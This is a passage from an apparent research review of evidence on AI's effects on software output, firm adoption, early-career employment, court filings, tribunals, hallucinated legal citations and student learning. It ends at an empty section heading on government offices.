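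Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, which could make any tool look useful. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the previous year because many apparent non-adopters today may be using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how each developer's output changed from the preceding 11 weeks. Their main estimates use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial excitement has passed.

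As a check, they applied the method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Even if the whole rise came from busy people adopting new tools, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% rise in commits with interactive agents.

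| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The best-known results are that AI raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Both are sums across a row of the table, so they assume that the effects of different tools, measured on partly different people, add up. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but by about 1% or less among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. This gap may be due to differences between the developers who chose each tool. Each release can also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

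Still, the decline from code to releases is too steep to dismiss, and it appears with autocomplete as well as agents. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage becomes $G$ times as large and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

$$G'=\left[\theta G^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\theta)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

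Here $\theta$ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of that output can substitute for human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.25$, so substitution is difficult. Even if $G$ becomes infinite, $G'$ rises only to $0.25^{-1/3}\approx1.59$. Applying the formula to all five steps from lines of code to releases reduces the increase to about 9.5%, so in this model a tool that only wrote code could not raise releases by more than that.

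Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice this ceiling, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests. The model is highly simplified and doesn't show which human task is slowest. Records from He and colleagues suggest it is code review. Testing can also delay a release, especially for software with a less thorough test suite than Bun's, and someone still has to decide which changes are worth releasing.

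### More apps, but no more use

Some of the additional software is reaching the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000.

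Demirer and colleagues then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after release. They counted downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on the App Store, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Android apps and kept declining for Chrome extensions. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a small audience.

These apps may be worse, or good ones may take more than three months to find users. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude improvements to existing apps, where established companies do much of their work. Still, the data make it unlikely that AI has caused a wave of popular new software.

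### Whether organisations only need time

A common reply is that companies have not yet reorganised around AI, and that releases will catch up once they do. Some evidence supports this. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests did not double until the tenth month after the order, and the gain was much larger in newer code. The researchers compare this with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked. Agents also reach further than autocomplete, which suggests that the bottleneck can move.

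But it is unclear whether the gains grew because of practice or better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their output rose sharply only when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that the model mattered more than months of experience. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the effects of practice and better models at their company. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

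Many of the company's changes were meant to let more code through without careful human review. The company will keep the extra speed if automated reviewers catch the important faults, but otherwise it will have to spend some of the time it saved on repairs later.

Reorganising a company also doesn't increase the hours that people spend using apps. The argument about reorganising is more convincing for software that companies build for their own staff, because they don't have to win customers for it and can see directly whether it saves work. That software doesn't appear in public GitHub projects or app stores, so the gains from it could be larger than these studies suggest.

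## Which firms use AI and whose jobs have changed

Programmers took up AI earlier than most people, so their experience is a poor guide to the wider economy. Researchers measure how far AI has spread by counting the firms that use it, the workers who use it or the hours workers spend using it. In the United States, these measures range from under 6% to about 41%.

### Firms, workers and hours

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Older figures aren't comparable because the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, a policy research group. Allen (2026)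 reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share under that wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

The share of firms using AI rose steadily, by about four percentage points in eight months, and firms seem to expect further growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Firms overestimated how quickly they would adopt it in 2023, but their forecasts have improved. TechInformed reports that over 20% of firms predicted in late 2025 that they would be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

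The Census count weights every firm equally, whatever its size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but 32% did when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 firms have 5 workers each and 10 firms have 100 each. If 15% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI, then 17.5% of all firms use it, and those firms employ 32% of the workers.

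In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them probably do so without their employer's involvement. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that about 40% of Danish workers in highly exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. A manager who answers a survey for the whole firm may not know about such use.

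Most users also spend only a small part of their day with AI. The economists who run the American workers' survey estimate that just under 6% of all working hours in 2025 involved generative AI, more than the 0.5 to 3.5% in Narayanan's slides. If users work average hours, they use AI for about one hour in seven.

| What researchers count (United States) | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms, July 2026 | About 22% |
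| Firms weighted by employment, around January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers, November 2025 | About 41% |
| Working hours, 2025 | Just under 6% |

Using AI more widely doesn't necessarily make a company more profitable. In 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey found that more large companies were scaling up their use of agents, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat. Profit is an imperfect measure, since companies facing competition may pass the benefit on to customers. But if agents were already saving companies large amounts of money, more managers would probably have noticed.

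### Which employers use it most

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarised the Census figures, reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 workers used AI by May, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer workers. Use among firms with under 20 workers barely changed between December and May. Figures up to August on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* show a similar gap between large and small firms.

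Some of this gap exists simply because a larger firm has more people who might use AI. If each worker had an independent 1 in 20 chance of using it, 19% of four-person firms would include a user, compared with almost every firm with 250 workers. Only 37% of those large firms report using AI, so their managers are probably counting official use and leaving out use by individual employees.

The information sector leads in AI use at 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance at 33.9%. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* also places professional services and education near the top, with agriculture, transport and construction well behind. Manufacturing is in the lower half. This order reflects how much of each sector's work consists of text, numbers and code.

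Comparisons between countries are less reliable because national surveys use different questions and samples. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish workers' use of generative AI as similar to that in the United States. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Two thirds of the managers used AI at least several times a week, but large firms were overrepresented and the survey left out most other industries. Neither finding is strong evidence about AI use in poorer countries.

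### The payroll records of young workers

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on the labour market so far appear "small and somewhat mixed", though they see some effect on people early in their careers. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers.

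In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In their main ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half a task if the model would need additional software. The ratings measure what AI could do, so an occupation can be highly exposed even if few employers use AI in it.

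The main comparison is between people of the same age. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19,$$

or 19%, below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared, because about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened.

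Older workers in the exposed occupations did much better, with employment in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and by 6% in the whole sample, so the records show no sign of mass displacement.

The gap for young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them, not because those in exposed jobs left or lost their positions more often than before. The decline was steepest in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage records, people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use Claude to help them with a task. Base pay barely differed between more and less exposed jobs, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

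Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly the first kind. This would explain why older workers in the same occupation have been safer, but so would several factors unrelated to AI.

### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

Critics responded soon after the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies facing higher borrowing costs may respond first by hiring fewer inexperienced staff.

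Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap in young workers' employment growth by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates. Growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for rate sensitivity. This is weaker evidence than the small change suggests, because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how higher rates affect office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is a better reason to doubt the interest-rate explanation.

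Over-hiring explains more of the early decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level around November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so they can't be a simple correction of pandemic hiring. The decline also isn't limited to technology, where over-hiring was most notorious. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

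The timing is still a problem for the AI explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Few firms were using generative AI even in 2023. In a February 2026 follow-up, the Stanford team considered start dates for AI's effects from 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). If the effects began in 2024, something else must have caused the first part of the gap.

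### Remote work

Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the fullest case for this, using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

They describe hiring a junior as an investment. In a simplified form of their model, a junior's value to a firm is

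$$V_J=\frac{y_J-w_J+\lambda V_S}{r+\lambda+\delta_J}.$$

Here $y_J$ is what a junior contributes minus the time seniors spend on supervision, and $w_J$ is the junior's wage. Juniors become seniors at rate $\lambda$ and leave at rate $\delta_J$, a senior is worth $V_S$ to the firm, and $r$ is the discount rate. If people learn more slowly at home, $\lambda$ falls and the firm waits longer for a senior. If supervision takes more effort, $y_J$ falls too. AI could also reduce $y_J$ by doing the tasks that firms used to give to juniors. The remote-work and AI explanations therefore both predict less junior hiring, so a decline in hiring alone can't show which is right.

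Remote work and AI also affect mostly the same people, since office jobs that can be done from home usually involve a lot of computer work. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to remote work and their exposure to AI. When they estimated the effects separately, each appeared to reduce the junior share of new hires, and a move from well below average to well above average exposure (two standard deviations) went with a fall of about five percentage points by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

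A high correlation between the two measures makes their effects hard to separate. If the ordinary correlation is also about 0.77, separating them makes each estimate about $1/\sqrt{1-0.77^2}\approx1.6$ times as uncertain. A regression can also attribute the effect to whichever cause researchers have measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that it could produce their result only if the AI measure were implausibly poor. They also found that, among firms with similar mixes of occupations, those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

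Other researchers reach similar conclusions. Economists writing on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, still found differences between younger and older workers when they compared occupations with the same AI exposure. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm from AI exposure (Temple University, 2026).

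Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a different pattern in payroll records. When they adjusted for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found a decline in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of hires. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and identified juniors by their role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and age.

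Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of routine work that a machine could read. A task is easier to give to an AI if a manager has already learned to explain it in writing and send it to someone at home. If remote work did prepare jobs for AI in this way, it would be a mistake to try to divide the decline neatly between the two causes.

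### Education and the choice of firms

Accounting for education weakens the payroll result more than accounting for interest rates or remote work does. Highly exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

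| Adjustment | Difference in growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

With all three adjustments, less than half the gap remains, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. But adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a plausible range. They also found a gap among jobs that mostly employ people without degrees, which the graduate explanation doesn't predict.

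Another reason for doubt is that ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average American firm, and their workforces include more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points and not clearly different from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference.

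Government employment records also support the payroll study. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used them to compare industries within states and found that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to ADP, although the size of the gap may be. In a summary of their August update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

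### What happened at firms that adopted chatbots

The studies so far mostly infer AI's effect from what people in an occupation do. Humlum and Vestergaard had data on which workers and employers had adopted it. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

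A comparison of chatbot adopters and non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This also held for people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings.

Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and offered training, 93% of workers had used one and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent some of the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, but too few had moved to raise average earnings.

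Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the best evidence against the simple account that firms buy AI and then stop hiring juniors.

The study's records end before the agents of 2026, which can complete much longer tasks than the chatbots of 2024. Comparing firms can also miss effects that reach all of them. If employers without chatbots also hired less because they expected to need fewer juniors soon, hiring would fall in both groups and the study would find no difference.

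Evidence from other countries is mixed, as Rost and Stephany's review shows. Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and employment among workers aged 20 to 29 in Germany, but it was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but no more clearly for junior posts than for senior ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found no distinct decline in junior hiring.

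German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany predicted that AI would reduce their hiring of both experienced staff and beginners over the next two years, with a larger cut for beginners. In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany asked some managers about standardised work and others about work that needed judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers asked about work that needed judgment were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These answers describe intentions, which may change when a vacancy comes up, but they suggest that juniors doing standardised work face the greatest risk.

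### Why unemployment can stay low

A long decline in hiring sounds incompatible with low unemployment, but unemployment also depends on how many people lose or leave their jobs. Suppose that a share $s$ of workers become unemployed each month and a share $f$ of the unemployed find work. The unemployment rate $u$ is steady when the two flows are equal, so that $s(1-u)=fu$, which gives

$$u=\frac{s}{s+f}.$$

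If, to use invented numbers, 2% of workers lose their jobs each month ($s$) and 40% of unemployed people find one ($f$), the steady unemployment rate is 4.8%. If both rates fall by a quarter, to 1.5% and 30%, unemployment does not change. People with jobs are less likely to lose them, but a graduate's chance of still looking for a first job after six months rises from about 5% to 12%.

Payroll records show that both hiring and separations have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of AI exposure, a pattern that resembles what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, names the low rate of hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. The hiring slowdown would have hurt them even without AI.

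Young people can also take different jobs. The two most exposed groups of occupations provided about 57% of employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022, so an 11% fall there would alone have reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations made up for most of this, so the total fell by only 1.9%. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop still counts as employed, even if they lose years of training and pay.

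Much of the remaining effect does not show up in the overall rate because young workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. In the Dallas Fed study *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also find a decline only among younger workers and infer a slight effect on total unemployment.

For the same reasons, unemployment among graduates is a weak test of AI's effect on their careers. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates, according to Rost and Stephany. This is good evidence against a wave of graduate unemployment caused by AI, but it doesn't rule out graduates moving into less suitable jobs. According to the institute's second analysis of the class of 2026, unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much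 less exposed to AI, so a general slowdown probably explains a large part of the rise.

### What would settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every worker in the country, including age and occupation. Such records would show whether the 19% gap exists outside ADP's clients, but to find its cause, researchers would also need to know which employers use AI and which let people work from home. The team can't add this information to ADP's data because the firms are anonymous.

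With such data, the most informative firms would be those with either heavy AI use or remote work, but not both. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should fall at firms that use it heavily even when everyone works in the office. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should fall at remote firms that barely use AI, and should recover when their staff return to the office.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough initial comparison of American states. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use of Claude, and fell least in those with the lowest. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but states with many Claude users probably also have many remote workers, which might also explain the pattern.

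Even with detailed records of firms, it would be hard to isolate AI's effect on hiring, because employers choose when to adopt it. A struggling company might buy AI and freeze recruitment in the same month for the same financial reason. The clearest answer would come from a large employer that introduced AI agents to its offices in random order and recorded whom each office hired over the following year or two. If offices that received agents early hired fewer juniors for the same kind of work than offices that received them later, AI would be the cause at that employer. To detect effects on firms that had not adopted AI, researchers would have to vary its introduction across whole regions, which would be much harder to arrange.

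Repeating the Danish study with records from 2026 is more realistic. The new study would cover agents as well as chatbots, and Denmark already has the records to follow the firms that adopt them and the young people those firms do or don't hire.

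## Courts, schools and governments

AI reaches public institutions in three ways. People use it when dealing with them, for example by having a chatbot write a legal claim. Staff use it in their work. Institutions may also change their rules, or the results they deliver, because of it. Only this third kind of change would transform an institution, and there are few clear examples so far. Courts offer the best evidence because they record every case.

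### Lawsuits without lawyers

Anyone in the United States may bring a civil case in federal court without a lawyer. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases, not counting those brought by prisoners, involved someone representing themselves. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

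Several details point to AI. Almost all the growth came from people who chose to sue, while defendants without lawyers became slightly less common. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was nearly absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy ran a detector of AI-generated text on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints.

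Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group, since they presumably have much less access. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because most prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so their share had little room to rise.

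The additional plaintiffs could be people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer or people who would not have sued at all. Zhang and colleagues' model allows for both. Suppose a claim is worth $v$. A lawyer costs $p_c$ and wins with probability $\pi_L$, while a person alone wins with the lower probability $\pi_S$ and spends effort worth $d$ on drafting. If AI saves a share $a$ of that effort, going alone is the best choice when

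$$\frac{(1-a)d}{\pi_S}\le v\le\frac{p_c-(1-a)d}{\pi_L-\pi_S}.$$

In an invented example, a lawyer costs \$10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person without one does \$3,000 worth of drafting and wins 30% of the time. Without AI, people represent themselves for claims between \$10,000 and about \$23,300. If AI saves 80% of the drafting, the range widens to between \$2,000 and about \$31,300. People with small claims start to sue, and some with larger claims stop hiring lawyers.

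The federal figures suggest that new plaintiffs outnumber those who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports 2,271 more self-represented plaintiffs per quarter after ChatGPT's release, and 1,017 fewer cases with lawyers on both sides. Even if all of those lost cases had become self-represented ones, they would explain less than half of the increase. The drop could understate switching, though, because new cases with lawyers may have replaced some of those lost.

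Plaintiffs who appear to have used AI have not had better results in court. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints in two large categories, one of them civil rights, for signs of AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities, but 61.1% ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs won no more often. AI may have encouraged people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, so the difference doesn't show that it made complaints worse. Some plaintiffs still value the access to court. A software engineering manager who speaks English as a second language called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

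### Whether people wait longer

The federal courts have not yet slowed down, despite more cases and more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases. Shah and Levy found that the share of cases resolved within 180 days stayed in its usual range, and cases with lawyers showed no general slowdown either. The 180-day measure covers only cases that end fairly quickly, so delays in longer ones could still appear.

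Britain's employment tribunals, where workers can bring claims free of charge, have become much slower. The average time from claim to outcome reached 59.6 weeks in April 2026, nearly three months longer than a year earlier, according to ARAG's *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* (2026). From April to June, workers brought 14,000 single claims and tribunals finished 6,100. Lewis Silkin's *Employment Tribunal Delays* (2026) puts the number still open in June at 70,000, up 51% in a year.

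AI use shows most clearly in applications for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on full pay until the hearing. In June guidance, Employment Tribunals (2026) reported a significant increase in these applications, "often indicating use of artificial intelligence". The tribunals used to receive perhaps 20 a year across Great Britain and now receive about 20 a month, according to the Law Gazette. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* gives 20 a month for each regional office, but it also reports a 1,200% increase, which fits only the lower, national figure. The article describes a health-service employee who used the chatbot Grok to write a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge he meant to rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which.

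About 240 emergency applications a year are too few to explain the backlog in a system that received 52,840 claims in 2025/26. According to ARAG, new claims rose by 36% that year while completed cases fell by almost 13%. If both had stayed at the previous year's levels, the backlog would have grown by about 7,400 cases, but it grew by about 25,500. The rise in claims accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference, and the fall in completed cases accounts for the rest.

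Nobody has measured how much of the rise in claims comes from AI. Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, sees "absolutely no sign" of an economic downturn, which is the usual cause of such rises, and points to AI. But EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges call the evidence on how AI affects the complexity of claims anecdotal. Publicity about the Employment Rights Act 2025 may also have prompted people to claim, although the Act's main extension of unfair-dismissal rights doesn't start until January 2027.

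Employment tribunals have a separate capacity problem. They tried to recruit 36 judges but found the equivalent of 25.5, according to Mondaq's *The Latest News From The National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that social security tribunals also received more cases, but completed more too. More claims therefore lead to longer waits mainly where tribunals cannot decide more cases to keep up.

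### Citations to cases that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The list contained 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had grown to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology company.

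| Date in 2026 | Cases on the list | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 1,174 | |
| 17 May | 1,455 | 5.5 |
| 10 October | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list is therefore growing quickly, but the monthly pace has stopped rising, at least since the spring. The increase is steeper over a longer period. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. About 60% involved people without lawyers.

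These numbers are a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts miss many invented citations, do not always mention those they catch, and often leave state trial decisions out of searchable databases. In a California dispute over a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases, and the other side copied them into a draft order that a judge signed. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) uses the case to argue that AI has added to lawyers' work, because they must now check that their opponents' citations exist.

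Judges mostly punish invented citations under duties that lawyers already had. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief written with Claude, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion, according to the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Other courts have responded to similar errors with anything from a warning to a suspension. At least one US state has changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

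### Judges and AI evidence

Judges use AI themselves, though most don't use it often. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges. Only 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used such tools daily or weekly. If none of the judges who didn't reply had used AI, the share of all 502 who had would be about 13%.

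The federal courts have moved slowly on the harder problem of how to treat evidence produced by AI. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a technician who merely operates a facial-recognition program presents the match. In 2025, after long study, the federal evidence rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to AI output presented without an expert.

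The committee decided in May 2026 not to adopt proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 yet. In his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The revised draft covers only AI, normally requires an expert to explain the system, and requires notice to the other side. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

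### Students, examinations and learning

Students adopted AI much faster than courts did. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found in its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* that 92% of undergraduates used AI, and that the share using it for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. These figures cover uses from explaining a concept to writing an essay, so they are weak evidence of how much students learn.

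The best-known experiment shows that the design of the tool matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a tutor version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48% and the tutor version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as them.

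A World Bank trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. Students who attended six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and a teacher gained roughly 0.2 standard deviations in English. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. Both trials used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models could tutor better or make it easier for students to avoid the work.

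Universities have begun to change how they assess students, since an unsupervised essay no longer reliably shows what a student can do alone. The University of Sydney, for example, separates supervised assessments, where it can control the use of AI, from open ones, where students may generally use it. This protects a degree's value as evidence of what a student can do, but it doesn't show whether students are learning more or less.

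### Time saved in government offices

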